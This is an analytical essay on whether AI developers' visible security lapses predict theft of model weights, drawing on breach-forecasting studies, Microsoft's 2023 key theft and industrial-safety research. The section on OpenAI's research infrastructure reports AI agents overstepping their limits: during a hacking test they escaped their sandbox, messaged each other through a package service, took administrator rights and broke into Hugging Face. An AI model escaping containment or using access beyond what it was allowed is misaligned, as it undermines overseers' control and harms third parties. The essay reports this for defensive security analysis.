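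Logs can also contain credentials, because programs often record the requests they send each other, and a request may include the key that authorises it. A key that only lets a program query a public chatbot is of little use to someone looking for weights, but they could use a key to a store of model files, such as the Hugging Face token that Wiz found. Nobody tested which kind of key DeepSeek's open database contained.

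The inference server always links a product to the weights, because it has to hold a copy of them and process text from strangers. Developers put other machines between users and that server, but those machines have privileges of their own. SecurityWeek describes a flaw in ChatGPT's custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users build for particular purposes and can connect to outside services. The flaw let a user make OpenAI's server send requests on the user's behalf, and it exposed part of the underlying cloud infrastructure. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and quickly fixed it.

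Christopher Jess of the security firm Black Duck told the outlet that a single request of this kind can lead to internal services and "privileged cloud identities". A cloud identity is a credential that lets a machine use other services without a person logging in. Whether a flaw like this endangers the weights depends on what the affected machine is allowed to read. The server that connects a chatbot to a calendar does not need to read weight files, and a careful developer would not give it access to them.

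Inference servers also make egress limits harder to apply, because they have to send data out to users. Suppose one server produces 10,000 tokens a second at about 4.5 bytes each, or 45 kilobytes of text a second. If the developer capped the server's output at that rate, sending out a terabyte would take 257 days. But a popular product needs many such servers, and a thief who controlled 100 of them could send a different part of the file from each and finish in under three days.

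A much tighter limit would interfere with the product. RAND's example for SL4 allows data equal to 5 percent of the weights' size to leave each year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or about 350 tokens a second across all users, enough for perhaps a handful of simultaneous conversations. A public chatbot could not run under such a limit, though a research cluster might. This control therefore gives the least protection to the copies of the weights that serve the public, so a serious fault in the systems around those copies deserves more attention than one in a marketing website.

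### The state of OpenAI's research infrastructure

The separation argument usually assumes that developers protect their inner systems better than their outer ones. Outsiders can rarely check this, but in August 2026 OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its research infrastructure. Before that, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had escaped from a test of their hacking skills, moved through OpenAI's internal systems and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's president, Brockman, acknowledged in *The Defender's Window* that the agents had penetrated the company's research infrastructure.

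The agents were supposed to work in closed environments without free access to the internet. They could install software through an internal service that supplied approved packages. According to OpenAI, many research workloads shared one credential for this service by design. Sharing a credential avoids the work of issuing and tracking one for each workload, but misuse of it affects all of them and makes it harder for investigators to work out who did what.

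OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the package service to exchange messages with other agents, and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity on the research network. The staff on duty traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights this decision. On 5 July, after the package service had become overloaded and failed, investigators found that agents had gained administrator rights over it.

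OpenAI then took the service offline, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads, and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 9 July, agents had found another, previously unknown flaw in the same service and were back on the internet. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July and began to contain it the next day. It said the incident responders had not understood in early July what the messages between agents meant.

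This does not show that a product fault would have led to OpenAI's weights. The agents started inside the research environment, on computers OpenAI had given them to work on, whereas someone who finds an open database starts outside. Controlling a package service also does not give someone permission to read weight files, although the service matters because research machines install software from it.

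The incident does weaken the assumption that the inner systems are much more secure. It involved a shared credential and a warning that did not lead to decisive action. Both problems are familiar from the application layer, where xAI left a published key working for almost two months after an automated alert. OpenAI's case was harder in some ways, because the agents were skilled and used previously unknown flaws. But the shared credential was a design choice, and the first warnings came about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

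It also shows a weakness of controls on outgoing data. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got out through the package service, which OpenAI had provided so that workloads would not need to contact public sites themselves. A cap on data volume might still have slowed the removal of a very large file, but only if it also applied to traffic through that service.

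To repair its research infrastructure, OpenAI plans to strengthen network and access protections across all its research systems, confine programs more tightly with several layers of defence, test its security automatically and regularly, and improve monitoring and alerts. It also concluded that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack have to be independent of each other. In the invented example of the four barriers, an attack succeeds once in 256 attempts if the barriers are independent, compared with once in 16 if they are not.

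In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. A few days later it hired Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hiring Hacktron, whose researchers had got in through the help forum, suggests that OpenAI now treats such connections as part of its own security. These announcements don't yet show how much the company has improved.

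### Lapses as evidence about algorithmic insights

A company can protect its weights and still lose much of what makes them valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine the protection of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that substantially improve AI systems. A competitor with the right insight might train a similar model for less money, and some insights could make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain.

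Weights are files, so a developer can count the copies, restrict access to them and monitor the routes by which they could be taken. Insights are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and employees' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors against insights, compared with 38 in RAND's earlier list for weights, and warn that digital controls alone are not enough. Limits on outgoing data don't stop someone from copying a few lines of code, which would pass quickly through even a very strict cap.

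Their main recommendation is that a company compartmentalise its knowledge so that few people and few systems hold a complete insight. This is harder for insights than for weights, because researchers make progress by talking to each other and reading each other's code. A company might need isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication at the two highest of their five levels, while at the two lowest it mostly needs to apply ordinary business security consistently.

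Most lapses are also failures of ordinary business security, often in systems that hold insights. The intruder in OpenAI's staff forum reportedly never got near the weights but did learn about the company's technologies. Hacktron's researchers could have read internal code. Anthropic's leak of Claude Code showed competitors how the company had built a successful product, and they didn't need its weights to learn from it. Each incident is therefore better evidence of how well the company protects its insights than of how well it protects its weights.

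The unencrypted device data from DeepSeek's iPhone app would not help a competitor learn how to train a model, and neither would most users' conversations. But when a lapse exposes code, internal messages or design documents, the company's insights may already have leaked, while an attacker would still need several more steps to steal the weights.

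## Do visible security faults predict breaches at companies in general?

Several research teams have shown, using large datasets, that organisations with more visible security faults suffer more incidents. However, any one fault is a weak predictor, and the most accurate forecasts also use other information, such as how many of an organisation's machines are already sending spam. Nobody has tested whether these methods predict the theft of model weights, and most of the incidents studied were very different from such theft.

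The studies judge an organisation's security from what outsiders can observe over the internet without its cooperation, which is called external measurement. Their results matter most for lapses that don't bring an attacker close to the weights, such as the faults in DeepSeek's iPhone app, because these can only be indirect evidence of how well a company protects its weights.

### Mismanaged networks and malicious traffic

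Many people in network security believed, mostly from anecdotes, that badly run networks cause much of the trouble on the internet. Zhang, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) tested this belief in *On the Mismanagement and Maliciousness of Networks* with scans of the whole internet. They chose eight faults that outsiders can detect and that go against published good practice, including mail servers that forward messages for strangers, websites whose security certificates browsers do not trust, and open DNS resolvers. The 27 million open resolvers look up internet addresses for anyone who asks, which helps attackers flood other people's machines with traffic.

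The researchers measured harm by the share of each network's addresses that appeared on any of 12 blacklists. These lists record machines that have sent spam, hosted phishing sites or malware, or probed other machines for weaknesses. The researchers ranked the networks on each fault, combined most of these rankings into an overall mismanagement score, and compared the score with the blacklist results. The correlation was 0.64, where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they match exactly.

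That strong relationship holds for the combined score. The individual faults were much more weakly correlated with each other, so finding one is weak evidence that a network has the others. The eight faults form 28 pairs, of which two had a moderate correlation, 14 had a weak one, and 12 had almost none. The median was about 0.12. A network that neglected its mail servers, for example, was only slightly more likely than others to run open resolvers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that an organisation's culture explains the correlations that do exist.

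The researchers also argue that mismanagement causes malicious activity, because the relationship remained after they controlled for national wealth and for the number of customers and partners each network had. With so few controls, other explanations remain possible. They studied autonomous systems, which are sections of the internet that each have one operator but may serve many unrelated customers. A blacklisted address shows that a machine is misbehaving, but not that anyone has stolen data.

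### Forecasting reported incidents

Some of the same researchers then tried to predict incidents at individual organisations. For *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues gathered more than 1,000 incident reports from three public collections. About 700 came from the VERIS Community Database, maintained by a team at the telecoms company Verizon. Two of the researchers, Manish Karir and Mingyan Liu, were affiliated with QuadMetrics, which sold security scores, so they had a commercial interest in showing that such forecasts work.

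The researchers described each organisation with 258 measured characteristics. Only five were misconfigurations, all taken from the earlier study. Most of the others recorded how many of the organisation's addresses appeared on blacklists each day.

| Group of features | Number | Importance in the full classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigurations | 5 | 0.32 |
| Daily counts of blacklisted addresses over 60 days, for spam, phishing and scanning | 180 | 0.30 |
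| Statistics on how those counts rose and fell over 60 days | 36 | 0.26 |
| The same statistics over the latest 14 days | 36 | 0.02 |
| Size of the organisation, in internet addresses | 1 | 0.10 |

The classifier was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their outputs into a risk score between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained it on roughly the earlier half of the incidents and a similar number of organisations that had reported none, then tested it on the later incidents and a much larger set of non-victims. The test was a real forecast because they split the incidents by date and measured the misconfigurations before any of the incidents happened. They repeated the test 20 times with different random non-victims and averaged the results.

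Users of such a classifier have to choose the score at which it flags an organisation. At one setting, it flagged 90% of later victims and 10% of non-victims. Because breaches are rare, most of the organisations flagged at that setting would still report no breach. A stricter setting flagged 80% of victims and 5% of non-victims. For incidents in the Verizon collection, the results held up when the researchers forecast up to a year ahead instead of a month.

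The importance figures in the table measure how much each group adds when the classifier already has all the others. Misconfigurations rank highest on this measure, but they gave the worst predictions when Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on one group at a time. Likewise, an outsider who finds an open database usually knows of only one misconfiguration and has no record of malicious activity.

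The group of features that best predicted breaches on its own was the statistics on how blacklist counts changed. They reflect how long an organisation's machines stay compromised and how often they are compromised again, which depends on how quickly staff notice and fix problems. Liu and colleagues think these features work well because people and processes change more slowly than threats do. That is a reason to treat xAI's two-month delay as stronger evidence about its security than the leak itself.

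In slides about their study, *Cloudy With a Chance of Breach*, Karir, Liu and colleagues list four organisations with scores of 90% to 97% from models built in mid-2014, before news of their breaches came out. Two of them were the health insurer Anthem and the US government's Office of Personnel Management. US officials have blamed hackers in China for both intrusions, so the method may sometimes pick out victims of espionage as well as ordinary crime. But four examples that the researchers chose afterwards are weak evidence. The slides also date the breaches by when they became public, so the intruders could have been inside before the researchers calculated the scores.

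### Botnet infections at 37,000 organisations

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used data from Bitsight, which sells security ratings and employed Jacobs at the time. The data consisted of 3.2 billion measurements of 36,982 organisations during 2015. Bitsight's researchers had identified each organisation's internet addresses by hand, and a second person checked each result.

The outcome measured was infection by botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Another company, Anubis Networks, had infiltrated the control systems of 120 botnets and could see which addresses were communicating with them. Edwards and colleagues counted the days on which each of an organisation's addresses was infected, then divided the total by the number of employees.

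The table sets their correlations beside those of Zhang and colleagues. A dash means that the researchers did not measure that sign.

| Visible sign | Correlation with blacklisted addresses (Zhang and colleagues) | Correlation with botnet infections (Edwards and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer file sharing | – | 0.73 |
| Open DNS resolvers | 0.59 | – |
| Untrusted or faulty certificates | 0.44 | 0.17 |
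| Outdated or faulty encryption settings | – | 0.18 |
| Open mail servers | 0.23 | – |
| Risky services open to the internet | – | 0.14 |

File sharing stands out as a predictor of infections, but it may cause them directly, because many files shared this way contain malware. Edwards and colleagues report that organisations with file sharing had 318 times as many infections as those without, other things being equal, but in their equation that figure applies to an organisation that shares one file per employee. Among organisations with any file sharing, 90% shared fewer than 0.02 files per employee, and at that level the equation gives a factor of about 12.

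The category of risky services is more relevant to AI developers' lapses because it includes several common types of database that accept connections from the open internet. Its figure of 0.14 is therefore the nearest available for a mistake like DeepSeek's. According to the equation, an organisation whose public services were all risky would have about 66% more infections than one with no risky services. That difference is modest, since infection rates in the dataset varied by several orders of magnitude.

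The faults predicted breaches even less well within single industries. When the researchers fitted a separate equation for each industry, only file sharing had a consistent effect in all of them. Certificate errors and faulty encryption settings mattered in only a handful. Comparing AI developers by their lapses is also a comparison within one industry.

Edwards and colleagues suggest that "security immaturity" produces both expired certificates and botnet infections, not that the certificates lead to the infections. In a preliminary check on a small set of data breaches, they found that breached organisations were more likely to have botnet infections and file sharing. They did not report whether those organisations had more exposed services or faulty certificates, the signs that most resemble AI developers' lapses.

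### Forecasts with and without other information

*Security Posture-Based Incident Forecasting* (Weber, Goodman and Mulugeta, 2022) used the configuration of organisations' public machines to forecast security incidents. It left out blacklists, which can make prediction easier because they record machines that attackers have probably already taken over. The study, published in the actuarial journal *Variance* with support from the Casualty Actuarial Society, drew 1,386 features from more than 700,000 machines. It covered 785 organisations, about 200 of which had reported an incident in 2017 or 2018.

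Weber and colleagues' classifier was right 73% of the time and raised false alarms for 25% of the non-victims. These figures are a better guide than Liu and colleagues' to what someone can learn from configuration alone. They may still overstate how much configuration reveals, because many of the features that distinguished victims were harmless settings and the size of the organisation also helped the classifier. Weber and colleagues concede that, compared with internal information, "external posture data do not reveal much about an organization's state".

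They also found that the result depended on the comparison group. They drew some non-victims at random from the internet and others from a list of 500 leading cybersecurity companies. The classifier was worse at distinguishing victims' machines from those of the cybersecurity companies. The researchers attributed this to size, since the randomly chosen organisations tended to be larger than the victims. AI developers, as technology companies, probably have more in common with the cybersecurity companies than with the randomly chosen organisations.

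*STRisk* (Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest accuracy. It compared 795 US organisations that had reported hacking with about 3,000 that had not. It measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen victim gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-victim. Guessing gives 50%. Technical features such as open ports and expired certificates gave 86%, and adding Twitter data, industry and size raised this to 98%.

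Two choices probably inflated these results. The tweets covered the whole period from January 2016 to September 2019, so for many victims they would have included reactions to the breach itself. The researchers also suspected that some non-victims had unreported breaches. Before the final tests, they relabelled 347 non-victims as victims because their models had classified them that way. The tests therefore counted the classifier as correct when it agreed with earlier models of the same type about organisations that may never have had a breach.

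Hammouchi and colleagues avoided the problem with the tweets in a further test, which covered breaches from March 2020 to March 2021 and used only data from before each one. The classifier predicted 43% of the breaches with three months of data and 71% with six. Those percentages match three and five out of seven, so the sample may have been only seven breaches. The test included only victims of breaches, so it doesn't show how often the classifier raises false alarms.

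### Do commercial ratings predict insurance claims?

Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard use external measurements to score each organisation's security. Buyers use the scores to choose suppliers and insurers use them to assess clients, but the rating companies keep their methods secret, according to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026). Outsiders can still compare the scores with the breaches that organisations suffered.

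Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, combined Bitsight's data on 62,000 organisations in 67 countries with its own records of incidents and claims (Araullo, *Gallagher Re study links cybersecurity gaps to higher insurance claims*). The fifth of companies with the weakest security controls were almost seven times as likely to make a claim as the fifth with the strongest, according to Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) reports that insurers could cut their loss ratios, the share of premiums spent on claims, by up to 16% if they dropped the riskiest clients.

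This is the best evidence that external measurement has practical value, because insurers lose money on claims and so want good predictions. But the sevenfold difference is between the two ends of a large and varied group, and two companies in the middle would differ much less. An insurer can also benefit from a prediction that is only slightly better than chance because it averages over thousands of clients, which someone judging a single AI developer can't do.

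Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, has produced similar findings. In 2022 it found that 14 of Bitsight's measures, including the overall rating, were correlated with security incidents (announced in ProgramBusiness' *Study Finds Significant Correlation Between Cybersecurity Ratings and Incidents*, 2022). It also worked with SecurityScorecard to compare ratings with claims, and they identified seven factors that predict breaches, according to an announcement in FF News. Ratings firms took part in this research or publicised it, and would have had little reason to advertise a disappointing result.

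Outside scans can't detect some useful predictors, such as whether a company rehearses its response to an attack. Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers about their own practices with their cyber insurance claims, and found that those that rehearsed were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident (Recamara, *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*). But the companies assessed themselves, and those that rehearse may also take better care in other ways.

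Weber and colleagues note that leaked credentials are one of the ten categories in SecurityScorecard's commercial ratings. But none of the academic studies measured published keys or source code, so they give no direct estimate of what xAI's key or Anthropic's leaked code would predict about breaches.

### What carries over to the theft of weights

The incidents researchers have studied differ greatly from the theft of weights. Liu and colleagues excluded physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders because external scans have little to do with either. That leaves out much of what RAND worries about, including bribed employees and intruders in the data centre. In the Verizon collection, their largest source, 368 incidents were attacks on web applications and only 16 were espionage. Of the roughly 450 incidents in the other two collections, at least 217 involved defacing a website or flooding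 it with traffic, neither of which requires stealing anything.

Unsurprisingly, faults in public websites help to predict attacks on public websites. Liu and colleagues make much the same point in explaining why untrusted certificates were the most informative of the five misconfigurations they studied. But model weights are stored on other machines, and the faults that would expose them may be impossible to detect by scanning.

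Attackers' methods differ as well. Criminals who scan the internet for easy victims attack whoever has left something open, and move on when they find nothing. A state agency that wants one particular model will keep looking for a way in, even if the company's website has no visible faults. Liu and colleagues say that their method does not aim to predict highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. They describe their results as closer to the chance that an organisation falls victim if someone targets it. That chance seems relevant to AI developers, which are obvious targets, but the classifier learned it mostly from attacks that needed far less effort than a state agency would make. The findings therefore apply best to attacks by the amateurs and opportunistic professionals whom RAND places at SL1 and SL2.

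A model that predicts one type of attack can be less accurate at predicting another. In *Scoring the Unscorables*, Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) predicted incidents from the technologies visible on organisations' websites, such as the software that manages their pages. Karir worked for SignetRisk Analytics, a risk-scoring company. A model trained and tested on general hacking incidents reached an AUC of 92%, but this fell to 79% when they applied it to victims of ransomware, which locks up data until the owner pays. A model trained on ransomware victims reached 87% on the same task.

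The general model still did much better than guessing, so some of what it had learned applied to both types of attack. But ransomware and ordinary hacking are similar, and criminals commit both for money. The drop in performance would probably be larger for an espionage operation against a research cluster. Bailey and Valdes took a similar view of energy companies in *Forecasting Cyber Security Incidents in Energy Delivery Systems*. They thought the features used by Liu and colleagues might keep some predictive power there, but expected to need new measurements and new models.

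It is also hard to tell which organisation a fault belongs to. Most of these studies link faults to an organisation through its registered internet addresses, which works poorly for firms that rent machines in the cloud. When hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues traced its address to the cloud company Linode, so they had to use measurements of Linode's whole network, which averaged the city's security with that of Linode's other customers. Sarabi and colleagues add that cloud providers often move addresses from one customer to another. AI developers rent many of their machines, so a scan of their registered addresses could miss much of what they run and attribute other organisations' faults to them.

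Researchers can avoid this by starting from web addresses, as Sarabi and colleagues did and as Wiz did when it found DeepSeek's database. But that method finds only systems that the company has given a public name. A well-isolated training cluster would not appear in either scan, however good or bad its security.

Liu and colleagues point out that breaches become public mainly when outsiders notice them or when the law requires disclosure because customers' private information is involved. The theft of model weights may meet neither condition, since copying a file leaves the original in place and the weights need not contain customer records. A study could therefore count a developer that lost its weights as a non-victim.

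For ordinary breaches, the studies support taking visible faults seriously, especially when a company has several of them or is slow to fix them. They give much less support to a judgement based on one fault, and Edwards and colleagues' results suggest caution about comparing companies in the same industry. Testing the inference about weights directly would require data on which AI developers had weights stolen and how many visible lapses each had beforehand. There are only a few leading developers, so even a complete record might not settle the question.

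## Do lapses reflect the security culture of the whole organisation?

Security culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how carefully an organisation treats security in all its systems. It probably links lapses in products to the protection of weights, but the link looks weak. A theft from Microsoft in 2023 shows that poor culture can put even a company's most closely guarded secrets at risk. However, studies of industrial accidents suggest that minor mishaps share causes with serious ones mainly when both happen in the same kind of work.

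### How culture could connect products and weights

The same executives set budgets and deadlines for an AI company's chatbot and for its training cluster. If they reward teams for launching quickly and never ask about security, engineers on both learn that speed matters more to the people who promote them. The company also hires both groups through similar channels and gives them similar training. An engineer who sees a colleague paste a password into code without consequences has less reason to be careful with their own.

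A poor security culture raises the odds of faults in every system, though it doesn't make any particular fault certain, so finding one fault is a reason to expect others. Poor culture would then be a common cause of faults in otherwise separate systems, much like the "security immaturity" that Edwards and colleagues suggested as an explanation for their results.

A simple model helps to show how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that culture affects both the security of a company's products and the security of its weights, and that nothing else connects the two. Measure each in standard deviations, a standard unit for how far companies differ from the average. Now suppose that an improvement of one standard deviation in culture makes products 0.6 standard deviations more secure and weights 0.5 standard deviations more secure. Multiplying the two effects gives the correlation between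 product security and weight security:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The square of the correlation is 0.09, so product security explains 9% of the variation in weight security. The other 91% comes from differences that an outsider can't infer from the products. The two effects are illustrative, since nobody has measured either at AI developers.

A correlation of 0.3 would still make product security somewhat useful for predicting weight security. If both kinds of security follow a bell curve, then of two developers picked at random, the one with the more secure products will also have the better-protected weights about 60% of the time. A developer whose products are one standard deviation less secure than average still has a 38% chance of protecting its weights better than the average developer.

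The illustrative effects may also be too large. Zhang and colleagues found a median correlation of about 0.12 between pairs of visible network faults. If culture alone produced that correlation and affected both faults equally, each effect would be only about 0.35. A single lapse is also an imperfect sign of a company's overall product security. If its correlation with product security were 0.5, its correlation with weight security would be 0.15, and the lapse would explain about 2% of the variation in weight security. Several lapses together would be a better guide.

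### Why a careful company might neglect its website

Security engineers are scarce, so time spent securing the company blog leaves them less time for the training cluster. Because a company can never recover stolen weights, while a defaced blog is embarrassing only briefly, a careful developer might put its best engineers on the weights and accept more faults elsewhere. Outsiders would see those faults and wrongly conclude that the company was careless.

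This allocation argument adds a second influence to the model, the share of its security effort that a company devotes to weights rather than products. Shifting effort towards weights makes them safer and products less safe, which lowers the correlation between the two. In the table, culture has the same effects as before, allocation is assumed to be unrelated to culture, and the strength of allocation's effect varies. These numbers are also illustrative.

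| Effect of allocation on product security | Effect of allocation on weight security | Correlation between product and weight security |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.30 |
| −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| −0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.12 |

In the third row, lapses reveal nothing about the weights. In the last, a lapse is very slightly reassuring.

However, companies also differ in how much they can spend, and a richer developer can afford to protect both its products and its weights, which pushes the correlation between the two back up. The allocation argument also works poorly for faults that take almost no effort to avoid. Setting a password on a database takes a few minutes, so skipping it frees very little time for guarding weights. Most of the work is keeping track of every database so that someone notices the one without a password, and a company needs a similar inventory to know where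 all the copies of its weights are.

To safely neglect a system such as its blog, a company needs some of the same habits it would need to keep that system secure. Someone has to make sure that the system can't reach anything important, and that this stays true as colleagues add logins and connect new services. OpenAI's help forum might have seemed reasonable to neglect until Hacktron's researchers used its login to reach internal code.

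A developer could still apply that discipline only to protecting the weights and be careless about everything else. A lapse is most worrying when it suggests that the developer did not know what it had connected or exposed, because the developer could also have overlooked a way to reach the weights.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with links to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, explains how the hackers got in.

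The attackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. When a user logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a token and sign it with such a key to show that the token is genuine. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens and enter accounts without a password.

Microsoft created this key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the process. It had no automatic alert to warn staff about ageing keys. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts and should not have opened the mailboxes of governments and companies. But at customers' request, Microsoft had begun listing the valid keys for both types of account in a single service, and it had not adequately updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart.

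The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul", and gave seven grounds. The first was this chain of avoidable errors. Microsoft had also failed to notice the theft, and learned of the intrusion from the State Department, which spotted it using logs that Microsoft provided only with a premium service. Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. In 2021 Microsoft had let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network. It had left an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for more than six months. In January 2024 it disclosed a separate intrusion, in which a group that the US government attributes to Russian intelligence had accessed sensitive corporate email and, it later emerged, source code. The seventh ground was the importance of Microsoft's products, which is a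 reason to hold the company to a high standard but is not evidence about its culture.

The Board wrote that any one of these failings "might be understandable" by itself, and based its judgement on all of them together. Someone who criticises an AI developer over one open database usually has evidence of only one comparable failing.

Even so, the case is a serious problem for the allocation argument. The Board called signing keys "cryptographic crown jewels", and Microsoft had the money and strong reasons to guard them. If companies reliably protected their most valuable assets first, these keys should have been among the last things to fail. Microsoft also stopped replacing keys, accepting a security risk to avoid another outage, which is what we would expect if the culture argument were right. OpenAI accepted a similar risk when it designed many of its research workloads to share one credential.

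The comparison with weights is imperfect. A signing key is tiny, so limits on outgoing data would not protect it. Microsoft had also designed its consumer login system more than 20 years earlier, while the leading AI developers have fewer old systems to maintain.

A bigger difficulty is that the Cyber Safety Review Board started with a known breach and worked backwards. People who look for cultural failings after a breach will probably find some. The Board reduced this problem by comparing Microsoft with other cloud providers, but it did not test whether faults in public products predict the loss of a closely guarded secret. It had Microsoft's full cooperation, and its evidence came mainly from the company's login systems and internal network. Critics of AI developers rarely have that kind of access.

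No one knows how the intruders got the key, either. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider theft and an attack with a quantum computer, and had not found the answer when the Board finished its review in March 2024. The Board could show how Microsoft's failings made the stolen key so useful, but not how they allowed the theft. That gap matters for model weights, because the theft itself does most of the damage.

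### Do minor and serious accidents have the same causes?

Safety researchers have argued for almost a century about whether minor mishaps reveal the risk of serious ones. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, on average one causes a disabling injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause no injury. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top. Heinrich also claimed that all three outcomes had the same causes, so a factory could prevent serious injuries by dealing with the minor ones. By the same reasoning, exposed databases would sit near the bottom of an AI company's triangle, stolen weights would sit at the top, and both would have the same causes.

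*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) examined the evidence for this claim. Heinrich had classified the causes of 50,000 accidents, but he gave each accident only one cause and apparently assigned all of them himself. The 1980 edition of his book, written with two co-authors, rejected the claim, noting that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary total disabilities. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities.

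Wright thought that both sides had confused the ratio of minor to serious accidents with the question of whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes. Neither the ratio nor figures on the type of accident can show that, so someone has to investigate why each accident happened. The same is true of AI developers' lapses, which commentators usually count without knowing what caused them.

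Wright therefore directly compared the causes of 240 incidents at one UK railway company. Some had caused death or injury, some had caused damage, and others were near misses. Wright identified 750 contributing causes and sorted them into 21 types, such as fatigue, poor communication and broken rules. If serious and minor incidents have the same causes, each type should make up a similar share of the causes in all three groups.

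Wright found no significant difference for 18 of the 21 types. The other three were more common in the serious incidents: problems with training, problems with procedures, and errors people made while reasoning through an unfamiliar problem. Training problems made up 7.7% of the causes in incidents with deaths or injuries but only 0.7% in near misses.

Wright called this "qualified support" for the common-cause hypothesis. Managers had investigated the serious incidents, while drivers had volunteered many of the near misses through a confidential scheme, so some of the differences may reflect who investigated them. There were also far fewer serious incidents than near misses, and the test could easily have missed real differences. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) later found support for the hypothesis on Dutch railways too, using cases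 in which trains had passed signals at danger.

These studies compared incidents in similar work, often involving people doing the same job. Wright points out that a driver may pass a red signal for the same reasons at two places, even if a collision is possible at only one. Some security lapses resemble this. The same careless habit that leads an engineer to publish a key to a test service might just as easily have exposed a key to a store of weights, since it is partly luck which key was in the file.

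The key that a member of xAI's technical staff published fits this pattern fairly well, but Anthropic's open file store fits it badly because the staff and tools involved probably had nothing to do with weights.

Research on other industries suggests that different kinds of lapses are less closely linked when they arise from different kinds of work. Wright describes a 1993 study of chemical plants that found little or no correlation between leaks of hazardous material and injuries that kept people off work, either within companies or between them. The safety researcher Hale found that almost all such injuries at one Dutch plant happened during activities like walking around or using the stairs, which have little to do with how well the plant contains its chemicals.

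Figures from the oil industry support the culture argument more strongly. Wright reports a correlation of about 0.66 between the number of deaths and the number of injuries that kept people off work, and of 0.47 between deaths and injuries that only restricted people's duties. Both correlations are well above the illustrative 0.3. But if nobody adjusted the numbers for workforce size, the correlations would be higher partly because larger workforces have more deaths and injuries of every kind.

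Hale proposed that only near misses with the potential to become serious have the same causes as serious accidents. For an AI developer, the equivalent test is whether the people who caused a lapse could have exposed model weights by making the same mistake. An outsider can sometimes make a reasonable guess from who made the mistake and which tools they were using.

### BP's falling injury rates

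On 23 March 2005, an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The Baker Panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety (slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once).

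BP had greatly improved its personal safety, but the panel found that relying on falling injury rates had given the company "a false sense of confidence" in the safety of its processes. At every refinery, the panel saw instances of apparent complacency about serious risks and of staff tolerating serious departures from safe practice. BP had collected some figures on process safety, but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident.

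BP emphasised personal safety and became fairly good at it, but under the same leaders it remained poor at another kind of safety. This is some evidence against the idea that one culture shapes everything a company does. An AI developer could similarly secure its apps and pay outsiders to find flaws in its website while leaving its research infrastructure badly protected. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) describes a similar problem across many industries, where figures for minor injuries have levelled off but large fatal accidents still sometimes come as a surprise.

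BP wrongly inferred from its good visible record that it was also safe in ways that were harder to see. Critics of AI developers infer hidden weakness from a bad visible record, which may be somewhat more reliable. A company might fix its visible faults just to look good, but it has no comparable reason to leave them open. A lapse could therefore be stronger evidence of poor weight security than a clean record is of good weight security. BP's case can't confirm this, because its visible record was good.

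The panel also found that a company can have several cultures, as each refinery had its own approach to process safety. At Cherry Point, managers and workers trusted each other and communicated openly. At Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, BP had not established that trust, although matters appeared to be improving at two of the three. Yet all five refineries shared some weaknesses, and the panel held the company's leaders partly responsible. Those leaders had given refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what they expected on process safety.

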